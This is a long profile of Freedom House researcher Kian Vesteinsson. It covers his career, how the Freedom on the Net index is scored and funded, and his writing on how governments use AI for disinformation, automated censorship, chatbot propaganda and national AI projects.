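# Kian Vesteinsson, Freedom House researcher on technology and democracy

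## Who is Kian Vesteinsson, and how did he come to Freedom House?

Kian Vesteinsson studies how governments and companies restrict or protect human rights on the internet. He is deputy director for research at Freedom House, a US non-profit that researches and promotes democracy and human rights. He is the only named author of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the latest edition of its annual report on internet freedom, and has worked on the series since about 2020. Before that, he worked at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and at Human Rights Watch, mostly on surveillance and privacy.

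Freedom House was incorporated on October 31, 1941, according to Wikipedia's *Freedom House*. Its founders included Eleanor Roosevelt; Wendell Willkie, who had lost the presidential election to her husband the year before; New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia; and the journalist Dorothy Thompson. It is now based in Washington, DC. Political scientists, journalists and policymakers often cite its flagship report, *Freedom in the World*, a yearly assessment of political freedoms and civil liberties in each country. Its researchers also track dissent in China and transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad, and other staff run a program to free political prisoners.

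*Freedom on the Net* is the organization's equivalent for the internet. Freedom House launched it in 2011, after a pilot in 2009. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) recall in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that people then hoped information technology would help prodemocracy movements. Each edition assesses selected countries from June to the following May. Vesteinsson presented the 2026 edition at an online launch, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in part in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. He told the audience that the researchers look at how easily people can get online, whether anyone censors the internet, and how far a country protects rights such as free expression and privacy. That edition covers 38 countries with about 71 percent of the world's internet users, and it records a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline in internet freedom. Hendrix and Jahangir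 (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that the US government paid for much of the project for years, until the cuts of 2025.

### Education and the defense lawyers' association

Vesteinsson holds a B.A. in Politics and Religious Studies from Pomona College, a liberal arts college in California. Both his staff biography, Freedom House's *Kian Vesteinsson*, and his author page on a law and national security website, Just Security's *Kian Vesteinsson*, list the degree. The two biographies match almost word for word on everything before Freedom House, so they are effectively one source for his early career, presumably supplied by him or his employer. Neither gives the year of the degree or the dates of any job.

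The earliest job listed in both is at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), a US professional association. Surveillance matters to defense lawyers because, if the police found a suspect through phone location records or a face recognition match, the lawyers have to understand the technique before they can challenge the evidence.

NACDL runs a unit for this, the Fourth Amendment Center, named for the constitutional amendment against unreasonable searches and seizures. Its staff train defense lawyers and give them technical help, according to NACDL's *About the Fourth Amendment Center*. When NACDL (2022) announced two new hires at the center, it listed electronic location tracking, government hacking, predictive policing and facial recognition among the center's concerns.

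At the association, Vesteinsson worked on digital privacy, police technology and national security surveillance, which are close to the subjects on the center's list. Neither biography places him at the center, however, and the 2022 announcement came almost three years after his first articles for his next employer. His title and years at NACDL are missing from the public record, and there is no known NACDL publication under his name. This account of the job therefore relies on a single sentence in his own biography.

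### Human Rights Watch

Vesteinsson worked at Human Rights Watch, an independent organization with a presence in more than 90 countries that investigates human rights abuses, publishes its findings and presses governments to meet their obligations. Freedom House gives his title there as senior law and tech policy officer, while his Human Rights Watch author page lists it as "Senior Officer, General Counsel."

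The two titles probably describe the same job, since the Freedom House biography says he staffed the general counsel's office, or in-house legal department, while also contributing to research and advocacy on human rights and technology, with a focus on surveillance in the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Lauren Camilli*, a profile of the general counsel, lists tax, media law, intellectual property, insurance, litigation and employment among her responsibilities. Campaigning on encryption is quite different from that work, so he seems to have had a legal-office job that also included policy work. How he divided his time between the two is unknown. Neither biography mentions a law degree.

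Human Rights Watch credits Vesteinsson with short articles on its website dated from October 2019 to January 2020, the only dates on record for his employment there. His author page names three of them and also has an entry for January 16, 2020, the day Human Rights Watch published *US Government Challenges Apple on Encryption (Again)* (2020). Given its subject, that article is very likely his too, though the match is based on the date.

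Vesteinsson argued at most length about encryption. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. In 2019 Facebook announced that it would extend this protection across its messaging services. That October, senior officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, including the US attorney general, William Barr, asked the company to slow down and to leave a "backdoor" through which law enforcement could read messages. Vesteinsson replied in Human Rights Watch's *Governments to Facebook* (2019).

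In the article, he grants that governments have a duty to investigate child abuse and terrorism, but disputes that reading messages is the only way to do so, since states have many other technical means of surveillance and investigation. He argues that if some governments got a backdoor, repressive governments would demand the same access and skilled criminals would eventually find it. Police would also gain less than they hoped because the more capable offenders would move to other encrypted tools, and less technical users would be left with weaker protection.

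The piece is short and has no figures on how many investigations encryption blocks, which readers would want in order to weigh the governments' case against his. He certainly wrote this one, since Democracy Chronicles' *Governments Ask Facebook to Ease Backdoor for Law Enforcement Agencies* quotes it under his name and his Human Rights Watch title.

The January 2020 article applies the same reasoning to locked phones. Barr had asked Apple to unlock two iPhones that belonged to a gunman who had killed three sailors and wounded eight other people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple designs iPhones so that its own engineers cannot open them. Human Rights Watch argued that, to comply, the company would probably have to write special software that weakened every iPhone, including those of the journalists, whistleblowers and activists who depend on them. The article also describes an earlier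 dispute over a California attacker's phone as part of a long campaign against strong encryption. Apple challenged a court order in that case, and the FBI eventually paid professional hackers to break into the phone. This suggests that investigators sometimes have another way into a phone, and Vesteinsson had made the same claim about messages three months earlier.

Vesteinsson returned to police technology, one of his subjects at NACDL, in Human Rights Watch's *Auditing Algorithms in New York City* (2019). City agencies were using automated systems in decisions about matters such as school assignments and public benefits, and a city task force had just recommended a central body to oversee them. A coalition of civil society groups also wanted an audit of each agency's systems. Vesteinsson sided with the coalition and focused on a gap in the city's plan, which exempted law enforcement's investigative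 tools.

His example was Patternizr, software the New York Police Department built to detect patterns of crime. By his account, the department's analysts trained it on ten years of crime data from the era of "stop and frisk", when officers stopped and searched people on the street in a way he calls racially discriminatory. He said a system trained on such records "could very well be replicating those biases". He had no test of the software to cite, but he was arguing that somebody outside the department should be able to run one.

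The remaining article, Human Rights Watch's *US Court Sends Mixed Signals on Net Neutrality* (2019), is about the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It is the only one of the group that doesn't discuss surveillance. Vesteinsson opened with firefighters in Santa Clara County, California, whose provider drastically slowed their data during a large fire in 2018 and would not restore the speed until the department bought a more expensive plan.

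Vesteinsson was responding to a federal appeals court ruling from that week. The judges largely upheld the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. They also struck down the part that stopped states from writing their own rules, and told the commission to consider how the repeal affected first responders and people who rely on subsidized broadband. Vesteinsson counted six states with some form of net neutrality law and urged others to follow, while warning that a patchwork of state rules would leave many people exposed to slowed or censored connections. He wanted Congress to legislate for the whole country.

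### From regional analyst to deputy director

All four articles deal mainly with the United States or with what its officials wanted from US companies. At Freedom House, according to both biographies, he first covered Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for *Freedom on the Net* before moving to a wider role.

No public source gives the date he joined Freedom House. His Human Rights Watch articles indicate that he was there until at least January 2020, if the Apple article is his, and the earliest publication Freedom House lists for him is the 2021 edition of the report. In November 2025, Iyer and Hendrix (2025) wrote in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* that he had worked on the report for five years. That could mean he started in late 2020 or that he worked on the five editions from 2021 through 2025. He therefore joined in 2020 or 2021, possibly after a gap between the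 two jobs.

There is also no date for the end of his regional work, but the articles he published elsewhere give some idea of it. In 2021 he wrote about Nigeria's ban on Twitter and digital rights in Zambia, and in 2022 about Twitter's lawsuit against the Indian government and internet policy in Southeast Asia. In 2023 he published on Chinese protesters and gave a keynote address on Cambodia's national election. After that he wrote about subjects that cut across regions, such as chatbots, fact-checkers and foreign influence on American elections, except for a 2025 chapter on Taiwan.

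Vesteinsson had a more senior title by October 4, 2023, when Hendrix (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*, introduced him as senior research analyst for technology and democracy. Hendrix also introduced him as one of the report's main authors, alongside Allie Funk, then Freedom House's research director for the same field. This is the earliest dated use of his title, but he may have held it earlier.

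Freedom House describes the job as managing research and writing for *Freedom on the Net*. He also contributed to Election Watch for the Digital Age, a Freedom House project on elections and the internet, and spoke for the organization as an expert on free expression, privacy and the integrity of information. The Just Security biography goes further, describing him as leading Freedom House's research on human rights online. He was still a senior research analyst on November 13, 2025, when Iyer and Hendrix quoted him on the 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net*.

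Less than a year later, Freedom House's *REPORT LAUNCH* (2026), the announcement for the event of October 22, 2026, listed him as "Deputy Director, Research", and Hendrix used an equivalent title for him on November 8. He was therefore promoted between mid-November 2025 and late October 2026.

A reader who looks him up may well find his older title, senior research analyst, first. It appears in his staff biography and at Just Security, both undated, and in Freedom House's *Our Experts*, a staff list with a 2026 copyright line. Copyright years on websites often change automatically, so that line is weak evidence that he still held the title in 2026. The launch announcement has a known date and is the better guide to his present post.

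Vesteinsson's new title does not include the words "technology and democracy". His colleague Jennifer Brody is deputy director of policy and advocacy for technology and democracy. In keeping with their roles, he presented the findings at the launch, and she explained what governments and companies should do about them. Freedom House has not published a description of his post, so it is unclear whether he also has a role in its research beyond the internet.

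## What is his part in Freedom on the Net, and how is the report made?

Vesteinsson has been an author of the main essay in *Freedom on the Net* every year since 2022. The essay opens each edition and presents the year's global findings. It draws on scores and reports for individual countries, which many more people work on.

| Edition | Main essay | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* | Adrian Shahbaz, Allie Funk |
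| 2022 | *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet* | Shahbaz, Funk, Vesteinsson |
| 2023 | *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* | Funk, Shahbaz, Vesteinsson |
| 2024 | *The Struggle for Trust Online* | Funk, Vesteinsson, Grant Baker |
| 2025 | *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* | Vesteinsson, Baker |
| 2026 | *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* | Vesteinsson |

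Freedom House's staff biography lists the 2021 edition among his featured reports but calls him a co-author of only the next three editions. In 2021 he was probably still a regional analyst.

Of Vesteinsson's co-authors, Shahbaz has the longest record on the report. Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) lists him on the research team, and in 2025 he commented on the draft findings. Funk told Hendrix in 2023 that she had worked on the report for six years, and she was still research director for the 2025 edition. Baker was a research analyst on that team.

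The essays have named authors but also present Freedom House's findings. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) gives a citation that lists six staff members as editors of that year's report, with Vesteinsson first. Two other people edited the text, and five gave feedback on the findings. The 2026 essay is the best guide to how he writes on his own, but he wrote it for his employer, so a sentence from it isn't necessarily his personal opinion.

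### How a country gets its score

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide the researchers. Each question has a maximum of between three and six points, and a freer country gets more of them. The questions fall into three groups:

| Group | Questions | Points | Examples of what researchers assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Infrastructure, prices, shutdowns, independence of regulators |
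| Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocked websites, forced deletions, self-censorship, manipulation |
| Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Laws, arrests, surveillance, violence, cyberattacks |

The points add up to a total from 0 to 100. A country with 70 or more is Free, one with 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and one with 39 or less is Not Free. Fast, cheap internet can't make up for repression, since a country with all 25 points for access and no others would still be Not Free.

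The index allows for some legitimate restrictions. Researchers ask whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, whether the rules are public, and whether the people affected can appeal. They also consider what companies and other private groups do, so the score doesn't reflect the government's conduct alone.

Iran shows how one crisis can affect a country's score on several questions. It had 13 points in the 2025 edition. During the next coverage period, its authorities shut down the internet, obstructed the tools people used to get around the shutdown, and imprisoned some people for their posts. Each of these actions counts under a separate question worth six points. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that Iran had the year's largest decline and joined China and Myanmar as the world's worst environments for internet freedom. China and Myanmar had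 9 points each in 2025, so if their scores stayed the same, Iran lost about four points.

That is a small drop for the longest nationwide shutdown the project has recorded, but Iran had few points left to lose, so the scale is poor at showing how much worse life online has become in a country already near the bottom.

The United States is near another boundary. Its score fell by three points to 73 in the 2025 edition and stayed there in 2026, and it would become Partly Free if it lost four more. Vesteinsson writes that the restrictions behind the earlier fall persisted. The score didn't fall again because it describes conditions during the coverage period, so a problem that continues at the same level doesn't lower it further.

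The labels attract attention, but a one-point change in score can be enough to change a country's label. Georgia had 70 points in 2025, the lowest possible Free score, so any loss would have changed its status. In 2026 it became Partly Free.

### The work of the country researchers

Until 2024, Freedom House recruited at least one researcher or organization to write a full report on each country. Staff trained these authors in the method, and they submitted a draft report with draft scores. At a meeting for each region, participants then challenged one another's scores and adjusted them against common guidelines. Staff edited the reports, then reviewed all the scores again to check that a given score meant about the same in every country.

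Vesteinsson described this work to Hendrix in 2023. More than 85 people had contributed that year, including human rights activists, journalists and lawyers. The researcher for each country lived there if it was safe; otherwise Freedom House worked with someone in exile or in the diaspora. Work started in January and February and finished around the beginning of October.

He thought it especially important to bring the researchers together. At a meeting they could learn, for instance, how events in Thailand were relevant to the fight for free expression in Indonesia. He saw the network as useful to its members as well as to the report, and called it "a privilege" to help them share information.

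The meetings also helped with scoring. Someone who follows a single country closely may struggle to judge whether its censorship deserves two points or three. Colleagues from neighboring countries can compare it with their own, and they can question a score that reflects one author's politics or personal experience.

### What changed after the aid freeze

On January 20, 2025, an executive order froze US foreign aid. Freedom House says that the freeze eventually ended more than 80 percent of its programs and activities, and that the organization laid off a large part of its staff. On March 4, the State Department canceled the grant that had supplied half of the annual budget for *Freedom on the Net*. Work on the 2025 edition would already have begun by then, according to the timetable Vesteinsson had described.

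The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, but Freedom House ended its longstanding contracts with researchers, and its own staff took over the research and scoring. They consulted outside experts about the scores for most countries. They also replaced the full country reports with summaries of key developments, and asked experts to check the summaries for only some countries.

The 2025 acknowledgements name 17 outside experts and three organizations, along with anonymous experts from four countries. Other people and groups gave advice but aren't named, so the count is incomplete. It is still far below the 85 contributors of two years earlier, and consulting takes less work than writing a country report.

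Vesteinsson discussed the cuts with Iyer and Hendrix in November 2025. He said public and private money had paid for the edition, including money from foundations and individuals who had kept up or increased their giving. "We could not have done this without the community of researchers and experts," he said. He added that Freedom House was still working out how to deliver the research each year.

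The report seems to have survived mainly on its older supporters. Of the remaining funders, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Google, the Internet Society and the New York Community Trust had all supported the 2018 edition alongside the State Department. The 2025 list adds the Dutch Postcode Lottery, the Internet Society Foundation and Proton, a company that sells encrypted email and VPN services.

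The 2025 edition covered 72 countries, which accounted for 89 percent of the world's internet users. In 2026 Freedom House paused coverage of 34 of them, leaving 38. In an essay that also asks readers for donations, Vesteinsson explains that it chose the remaining countries to represent a range of regions, types of government and internet controls. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the 2026 edition again relied on staff summaries, and that Freedom House consulted outside experts on only some countries.

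### Has internet freedom really declined for 16 years in a row?

Every recent edition opens with this claim, but Freedom House does not explain in its methodology how it calculates a global decline. The claim most likely means that more countries lost points than gained them, since the essays give these two counts right after it. *After 20 Years Global Decline These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* (2026), a Freedom House article on the sister report *Freedom in the World*, does the same, with 54 countries down and 35 up. The claim could also mean that the average score fell.

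On the simpler reading, the two latest editions support the claim:

| Edition | Countries | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as first published | 72 | 27 | 17 | 28 |
| 2025, current web version | 72 | 28 | 17 | 27 |
| 2026 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 14 |

The 2025 edition has two rows because its count of countries with declines changed. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) originally gave 27, while the web version of the essay by Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) now gives 28. A correction note at the end concerns the number of Free countries that improved and doesn't explain this change. The difference doesn't affect the overall result, but anyone quoting the figure should say which version it comes from.

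These counts show how widespread the declines were but not how large. A country that lost one point counts the same as one that lost ten, and Estonia counts the same as India, although India has far more internet users.

The number of countries covered rose from 37 in 2011 to 65 in 2014 and 72 in 2025, then fell to 38 in 2026. These changes have only a limited effect on the yearly claim, because the report compares each country's score with its own score from the year before. The 16th decline is based on the same 38 countries in both years.

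The 34 paused countries, which nobody scored, could still have changed the result. Among the 38 scored countries, eight more fell than rose, so the other 34 would have needed eight more rises than falls to cancel that out. That seems unlikely, because falls outnumbered rises by 10 or 11 across all 72 countries in 2025.

Global totals are harder to compare. Hendrix and Jahangir report that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users now live in countries that the index rates Free. That share falls whenever Freedom House pauses coverage of a Free country, even if nothing there has changed. Iceland ranked first in 2025 with 94 points, followed by Estonia with 91, but Estonia ranked first in 2026. Iceland was most likely among the countries paused, which may explain the change.

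The questions have been fairly stable. Freedom House's *FOTN 2014 Methodology and Checklist* (2014) already had 21 questions in the same three groups, although the subquestions have since changed to cover newer subjects such as generative AI. The scale ran the other way until Freedom House reversed it in 2019. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018), 0 was the best score and 100 the worst, with 0 to 30 counting as Free. Subtracting an old score from 100 gives the modern equivalent, and the three bands match exactly.

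The change of scorers in 2025 is a bigger problem. Before then, outside authors proposed the scores and argued over them in regional meetings. Staff now do most of this work. If they are a little stricter or more lenient than the outside authors were, some countries' scores will change even if conditions there have not. Staff always had the final review and still use the same guidelines, which should limit the effect. Freedom House could measure it by scoring some countries by both methods in the same year, but it describes no such test.

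The 2025 edition was the 15th and recorded the 15th consecutive decline, so Freedom House must count the first edition, from 2011, as a decline too. The only earlier scores came from the 2009 pilot. The first "year" of the streak therefore appears to cover two years.

Freedom House's own scores support the limited claim that internet freedom has been getting worse in more of the countries it covers than it has been getting better. The scores are weaker evidence of how far internet freedom has fallen worldwide since 2011.

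### Criticism of the scores and the funding

Political scientists have criticized ratings of this kind for decades. Most of their work is about *Freedom in the World* and other measures of democracy, so it applies to *Freedom on the Net* only by analogy. It concerns the indices, not Vesteinsson.

Some critics suspect that Freedom House favors US allies. Nils Steiner (2016) tested this in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* and found strong evidence that it had rated US allies too generously before 1988, and weaker evidence for the years after. *Freedom on the Net* started more than two decades after 1988 and uses different questions, so his result is a reason to check it for the same bias but doesn't prove the bias exists.

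Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) warned in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that experts may become more pessimistic over time, perhaps because the news is full of stories about democratic decline, and that this would lower scores even if conditions stayed the same. Little and Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in the past decade. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that these measures miss much of what makes a country democratic. They also found little sign that experts had become harsher.

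Some parts of *Freedom on the Net* are less exposed to this problem than others. Outsiders can check whether a government shut down the internet or jailed a blogger. Self-censorship, worth up to four points, is much harder to observe. So is covert manipulation of online information, the indicator whose score has fallen most consistently over 15 years, out of 21, according to Vesteinsson and Baker. Platforms and researchers put more effort into finding such campaigns during that period, so some of the decline in the score could come from better detection, though the campaigns they found were real.

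Criticism of Freedom House's government funding predates *Freedom on the Net*. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that Freedom House was in effect a propaganda arm of the US government. Freedom House responds to concerns about its funding in a statement of editorial independence, saying that donors "have no influence over the content of our publications." It also says that only private donations from within the United States pay for its research on that country.

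A statement like this is hard to verify from outside, but the scores offer some evidence. In 2023, while the State Department was still funding the report, the United States ranked only eighth, tied with Australia, France and Georgia, and Funk criticized Congress in her interview with Hendrix for failing to pass a privacy law. The US score then fell by three points in the first edition after the grant ended. Vesteinsson and Baker attribute the fall to specific events that readers can check, including the detention of foreign nationals over nonviolent posts, though a skeptic could see resentment in the timing.

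Other funders have interests too, so losing the grant has not settled the issue. Google helps pay for the index, which takes account of how technology companies behave. The Dutch foreign ministry is also a donor, and the Netherlands scored 84 in 2025, the sixth-highest total.

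## What does he say about artificial intelligence and repression?

Vesteinsson mainly argues that AI makes familiar kinds of repression cheaper and harder to notice. He writes mostly about how governments use it, for example to spread propaganda, remove criticism and watch people. In Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he and his co-authors defended that focus, arguing that the debate over existential risks from future AI should not overshadow the damage AI was already doing to internet freedom.

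His later work also covers sexual images made without consent, impersonation, and the emotional harm that AI companions may do to vulnerable users. He has published little or nothing on AI systems escaping human control, their use in weapons, or their effect on jobs.

Vesteinsson wrote much of this work with others, including the 2023 and 2025 essays and a 2026 article with Grant Baker. The best sources for his own words are the October 2023 interview that he and Funk gave Hendrix and the 2026 essay he wrote alone. The interview needs some care because the transcript attributes several of Hendrix's questions to Vesteinsson.

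### Cheaper disinformation

Many governments already manipulate online debate through people who pose as ordinary users, including officials, contractors and party loyalists. In the 2023 edition, Freedom House found such commentators working for at least 47 governments in the 70 countries it covered, twice as many as a decade earlier. Vesteinsson and his co-authors expected these networks to use generative AI to produce text, audio, images and video in bulk, then spread it through accounts they already ran.

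They found that people had used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 of the 70 countries. Vesteinsson told Hendrix that the true number was probably higher, since it is hard to tell whether a person or a machine made something. He said that many AI companies did not watermark their images and that chatbot text was becoming hard to distinguish from human writing.

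That is a good reason to think researchers missed some cases, though they can also mistake genuine material for AI output. The number is also old, covering a period that ended in May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, so the count reflects the beginning of the technology's popular use.

Vesteinsson gave Hendrix three examples from the 16 countries, and came to a fourth, Venezuela, when the conversation turned to the companies that sell these tools:

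| Country | What people shared | Why it worried him |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, February 2023 | A manipulated audio clip in which an opposition presidential candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote | It could inflame a tense election in a country with a history of election violence |
| Pakistan, May 2023 | A video with AI-generated images of women standing up to the military, posted by the former prime minister Imran Khan | People need to trust what political leaders show them in a crisis |
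| Brazil, October 2022 | A deepfake of a trusted news outlet reporting that President Jair Bolsonaro led the polls | It borrowed the credibility of a real news source |
| Venezuela, early 2023 | Videos of AI-generated presenters praising the economy on a news channel that did not exist | It could change how people saw an economy in free fall |

Only the Venezuelan case clearly involves a government, since state media posted the videos. Khan was in conflict with Pakistan's military establishment, which was persecuting his supporters. Neither the essay nor the interview identifies who made the Nigerian and Brazilian fakes. The 16 countries are therefore places where somebody used generative AI deceptively in politics, though given the essay's title, a reader could easily mistake the number for a count of governments that used it for repression.

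The Venezuelan videos came from Synthesia, a British company whose digital presenters read out a customer's script. Vesteinsson noted that the product has many ordinary uses, such as company training videos. He wanted regulators to learn from the case that a fairly harmless product can do serious damage when misused, and to look beyond firms that openly sell disinformation.

None of the examples includes a measure of how many people believed the fake. According to the 2023 paper, another set of Synthesia videos, which promoted the Chinese Communist Party through a fictional station called Wolf News, was of poor quality and did not reach many people.

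Even a fake that persuades nobody can do harm, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. This effect is known as the liar's dividend. In April 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan, an official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings of him disparaging his colleagues were AI-generated. Independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic.

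Two years later, Vesteinsson and Baker had stronger evidence that the networks of paid or automated accounts were using AI. Freedom House's 2025 report describes bots that posted ChatGPT-written messages promoting Ghana's ruling party before the December 2024 election, an operation that OpenAI disclosed. Influencers and commenters linked to the governments of India and Pakistan also posted waves of AI-generated content after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025. These cases fit the mechanism from 2023 much better than most of the original examples did.

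### Automated censorship

In 2023, Vesteinsson and his coauthors also described how governments get private companies to censor with AI. A government makes social media platforms responsible for removing banned content. It may require automated scanning or set a deadline too short for human moderators to meet. The platform then uses software to find and delete the content. Freedom House counted at least 22 countries with rules of either kind.

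In India, for example, the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat that occurred when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. Under Indian rules, the order also required the platforms to scan for other posts sharing the film. Vietnam gave platforms one day to remove what it called "toxic" content, and later explicitly told them to use AI. Nigeria's code of practice allowed 48 hours, though the authors did not know how far the new government was enforcing it.

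Automated removal is also less visible than a blocked website. Users may blame the platform or never notice that a post is gone, so the government avoids some of the public anger that open censorship provokes.

The authors object to laws that ban legitimate speech and then require software to enforce the ban, but they don't oppose automated moderation in general. It can detect influence operations, and it spares human moderators from looking at child abuse and graphic violence. However, even well-intentioned systems make more mistakes with slang and with languages other than English.

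But AI had not replaced older methods. In the same period, a record 41 governments blocked websites with political, social or religious content, and authorities in at least 16 countries restricted internet connections. Funk told Hendrix that automated filters cannot keep up when a protest suddenly fills the internet with dissent. Vesteinsson agreed, saying it is "a lot easier to lock up protestors" than to tell platforms how to adjust their algorithms during a crisis.

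His example was the November 2022 protests in China against the zero-COVID policy. China has the most advanced censorship of any country, but its censors did not at first catch the coded words and indirect references people used, and posts about the protests spread on Chinese platforms. Although the censors caught up and the authorities cracked down harder on VPNs, the protests still pushed the government into a rare nationwide retreat from the policy.

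### Do chatbots repeat state propaganda?

In 2023 Vesteinsson and his coauthors thought chatbots might help people get around censorship. Developers train chatbots on text from the global internet, including material that authoritarian governments suppress, so a person living under one of those governments could ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject.

Chinese regulators told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Chinese rules also require domestic developers to control their chatbots' output and training data. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* gives the example of Baidu's chatbot Ernie, which refused to answer questions about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square.

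The authors were also concerned about censorship that did not depend on such rules. Early research suggested that chatbots pick up censorship from their training data, so a chatbot trained on state-controlled sources could spread the government's version of events much further. In principle, this could happen to a model built in a democracy, without any official asking for it.

Vox's *The hidden way dictatorships are shaping what AI tells you* explains how state media can influence AI answers. A language model learns patterns from large amounts of text, and its answers can vary with the language of the question. Some languages are spoken mostly in a single authoritarian country, where state-scripted media may make up a large share of the text available for training. These outlets publish a lot and, unlike many scientific journals and commercial news sites, they rarely charge readers.

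In May 2026 *Nature* published a study on the subject co-written by the sociologist Hannah Waight. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, which appears to summarize the same research, reports that popular models had taken on the biases of governments that control information. The effect was strongest when the models answered in those countries' languages. Waight told Fortune (2026) that AI does not learn from the internet neutrally, because institutions and power have shaped the information there.

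The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence what chatbots produce, though they expected governments to try in the future if they weren't already. State media deliberately produce propaganda, but presumably for a human audience. On this evidence, the bias in chatbots is mainly a side effect of what governments publish and censor for other reasons.

Some evidence comes closer to showing deliberate influence. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reported that chatbots were repeating falsehoods seeded by Russia, China and Iran. A data void is a subject with little reliable information, so a planted story has few competitors. Whoever planted these stories clearly did so on purpose, but may have meant to fool readers and search engines rather than chatbots.

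Chatbots can also repeat propaganda they find while answering a question. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of the chatbot answers it examined on global conflicts, and that major AI platforms often cited state-aligned media. The 57 percent figure depends on which outlets the researchers counted as state-aligned, and a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it. The result is also weak evidence about training data if the chatbots found these sources through a web search.

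A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict all its opinions either. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four leading models, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

Deliberate control is much clearer inside China. In Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, Vesteinsson and Baker cite a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab. DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labor organizing than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, but it suppressed that information more aggressively. Chinese rules on chatbot output are the likelier cause, since gaps in training data can't explain why the model withheld information it had.

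The later research therefore supports the 2023 concern about training data, but does not show that foreign governments are systematically steering Western chatbots. In 2026, Vesteinsson wrote that AI models could reinforce censorship by regimes such as those in Russia and China.

### National AI projects

By 2025 Vesteinsson and Baker were more interested in governments that fund their own AI. Many leaders now want "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over AI models, the data that goes into them and the computers that run them. Vesteinsson and Baker see good reasons for this. A government may want to keep sensitive data in the country, share in the economic benefits, or support models that understand local languages.

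Vesteinsson and Baker worry that a repressive government could also build its censorship into the model. In early 2025 a Thai state agency released Pathumma LLM, a language model it had trained to "understand Thai context and culture." Thai law severely restricts criticism of the monarchy, and they fear that officials will treat such restrictions as part of the local culture. They expect the restrictions to end up in AI systems, but they have no test showing that Pathumma refuses questions about the king.

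They make a similar argument about surveillance. The United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States in May 2025. US officials had already scrutinized the Emirates' leading AI company, G42, over apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms, and the Emirati government has a long record of spying on human rights defenders. In China, police already use facial recognition to track protests. The paper cites a *New York Times* report that companies at a conference in Beijing advertised speech recognition software for the languages of ethnic minorities.

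National AI could also help a government cut its people off from the rest of the internet. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. If people can still use AI and other domestic services during a shutdown, the government has less reason to end it. Vesteinsson and Baker also point to a joint plan by Russia and Belarus to build AI on "fundamental and traditional values", which is similar to the reasons those governments give for restricting foreign websites.

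Much of this is prediction. The authors show that these governments censor and spy on people and are investing in AI, but they have less evidence of what the new systems do. They acknowledge this with words such as "may" and "could". They also argue that it makes sense to set the rules while governments are still planning and paying for the systems.

Most countries can't build these systems alone, which gives outsiders some influence. By the authors' figures, Taiwanese companies make 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML has 90 percent of the market for the machines that print them. An Nvidia subsidiary was also due to invest in Thailand's language model work.

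The article expands on the AI part of the 2025 report. It is the only AI article on Vesteinsson's author page at Just Security, and the site's archive of AI articles lists it under his and Baker's names with the date March 5, 2026.

### Narrow laws and AI agents

In the 2026 essay, Vesteinsson wrote that much of the policy debate about AI had been about safety and comprehensive regulation, while recent laws dealt with particular problems.

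He approved of some government measures on AI. In February 2026 the United Kingdom extended a law against creating or commissioning sexual images of people without their consent so that it covered AI tools. British authorities also investigated X's AI service, Grok, after the platform failed to remove such images, some of which showed the abuse of children. Australia decided to apply its age checks to AI companions.

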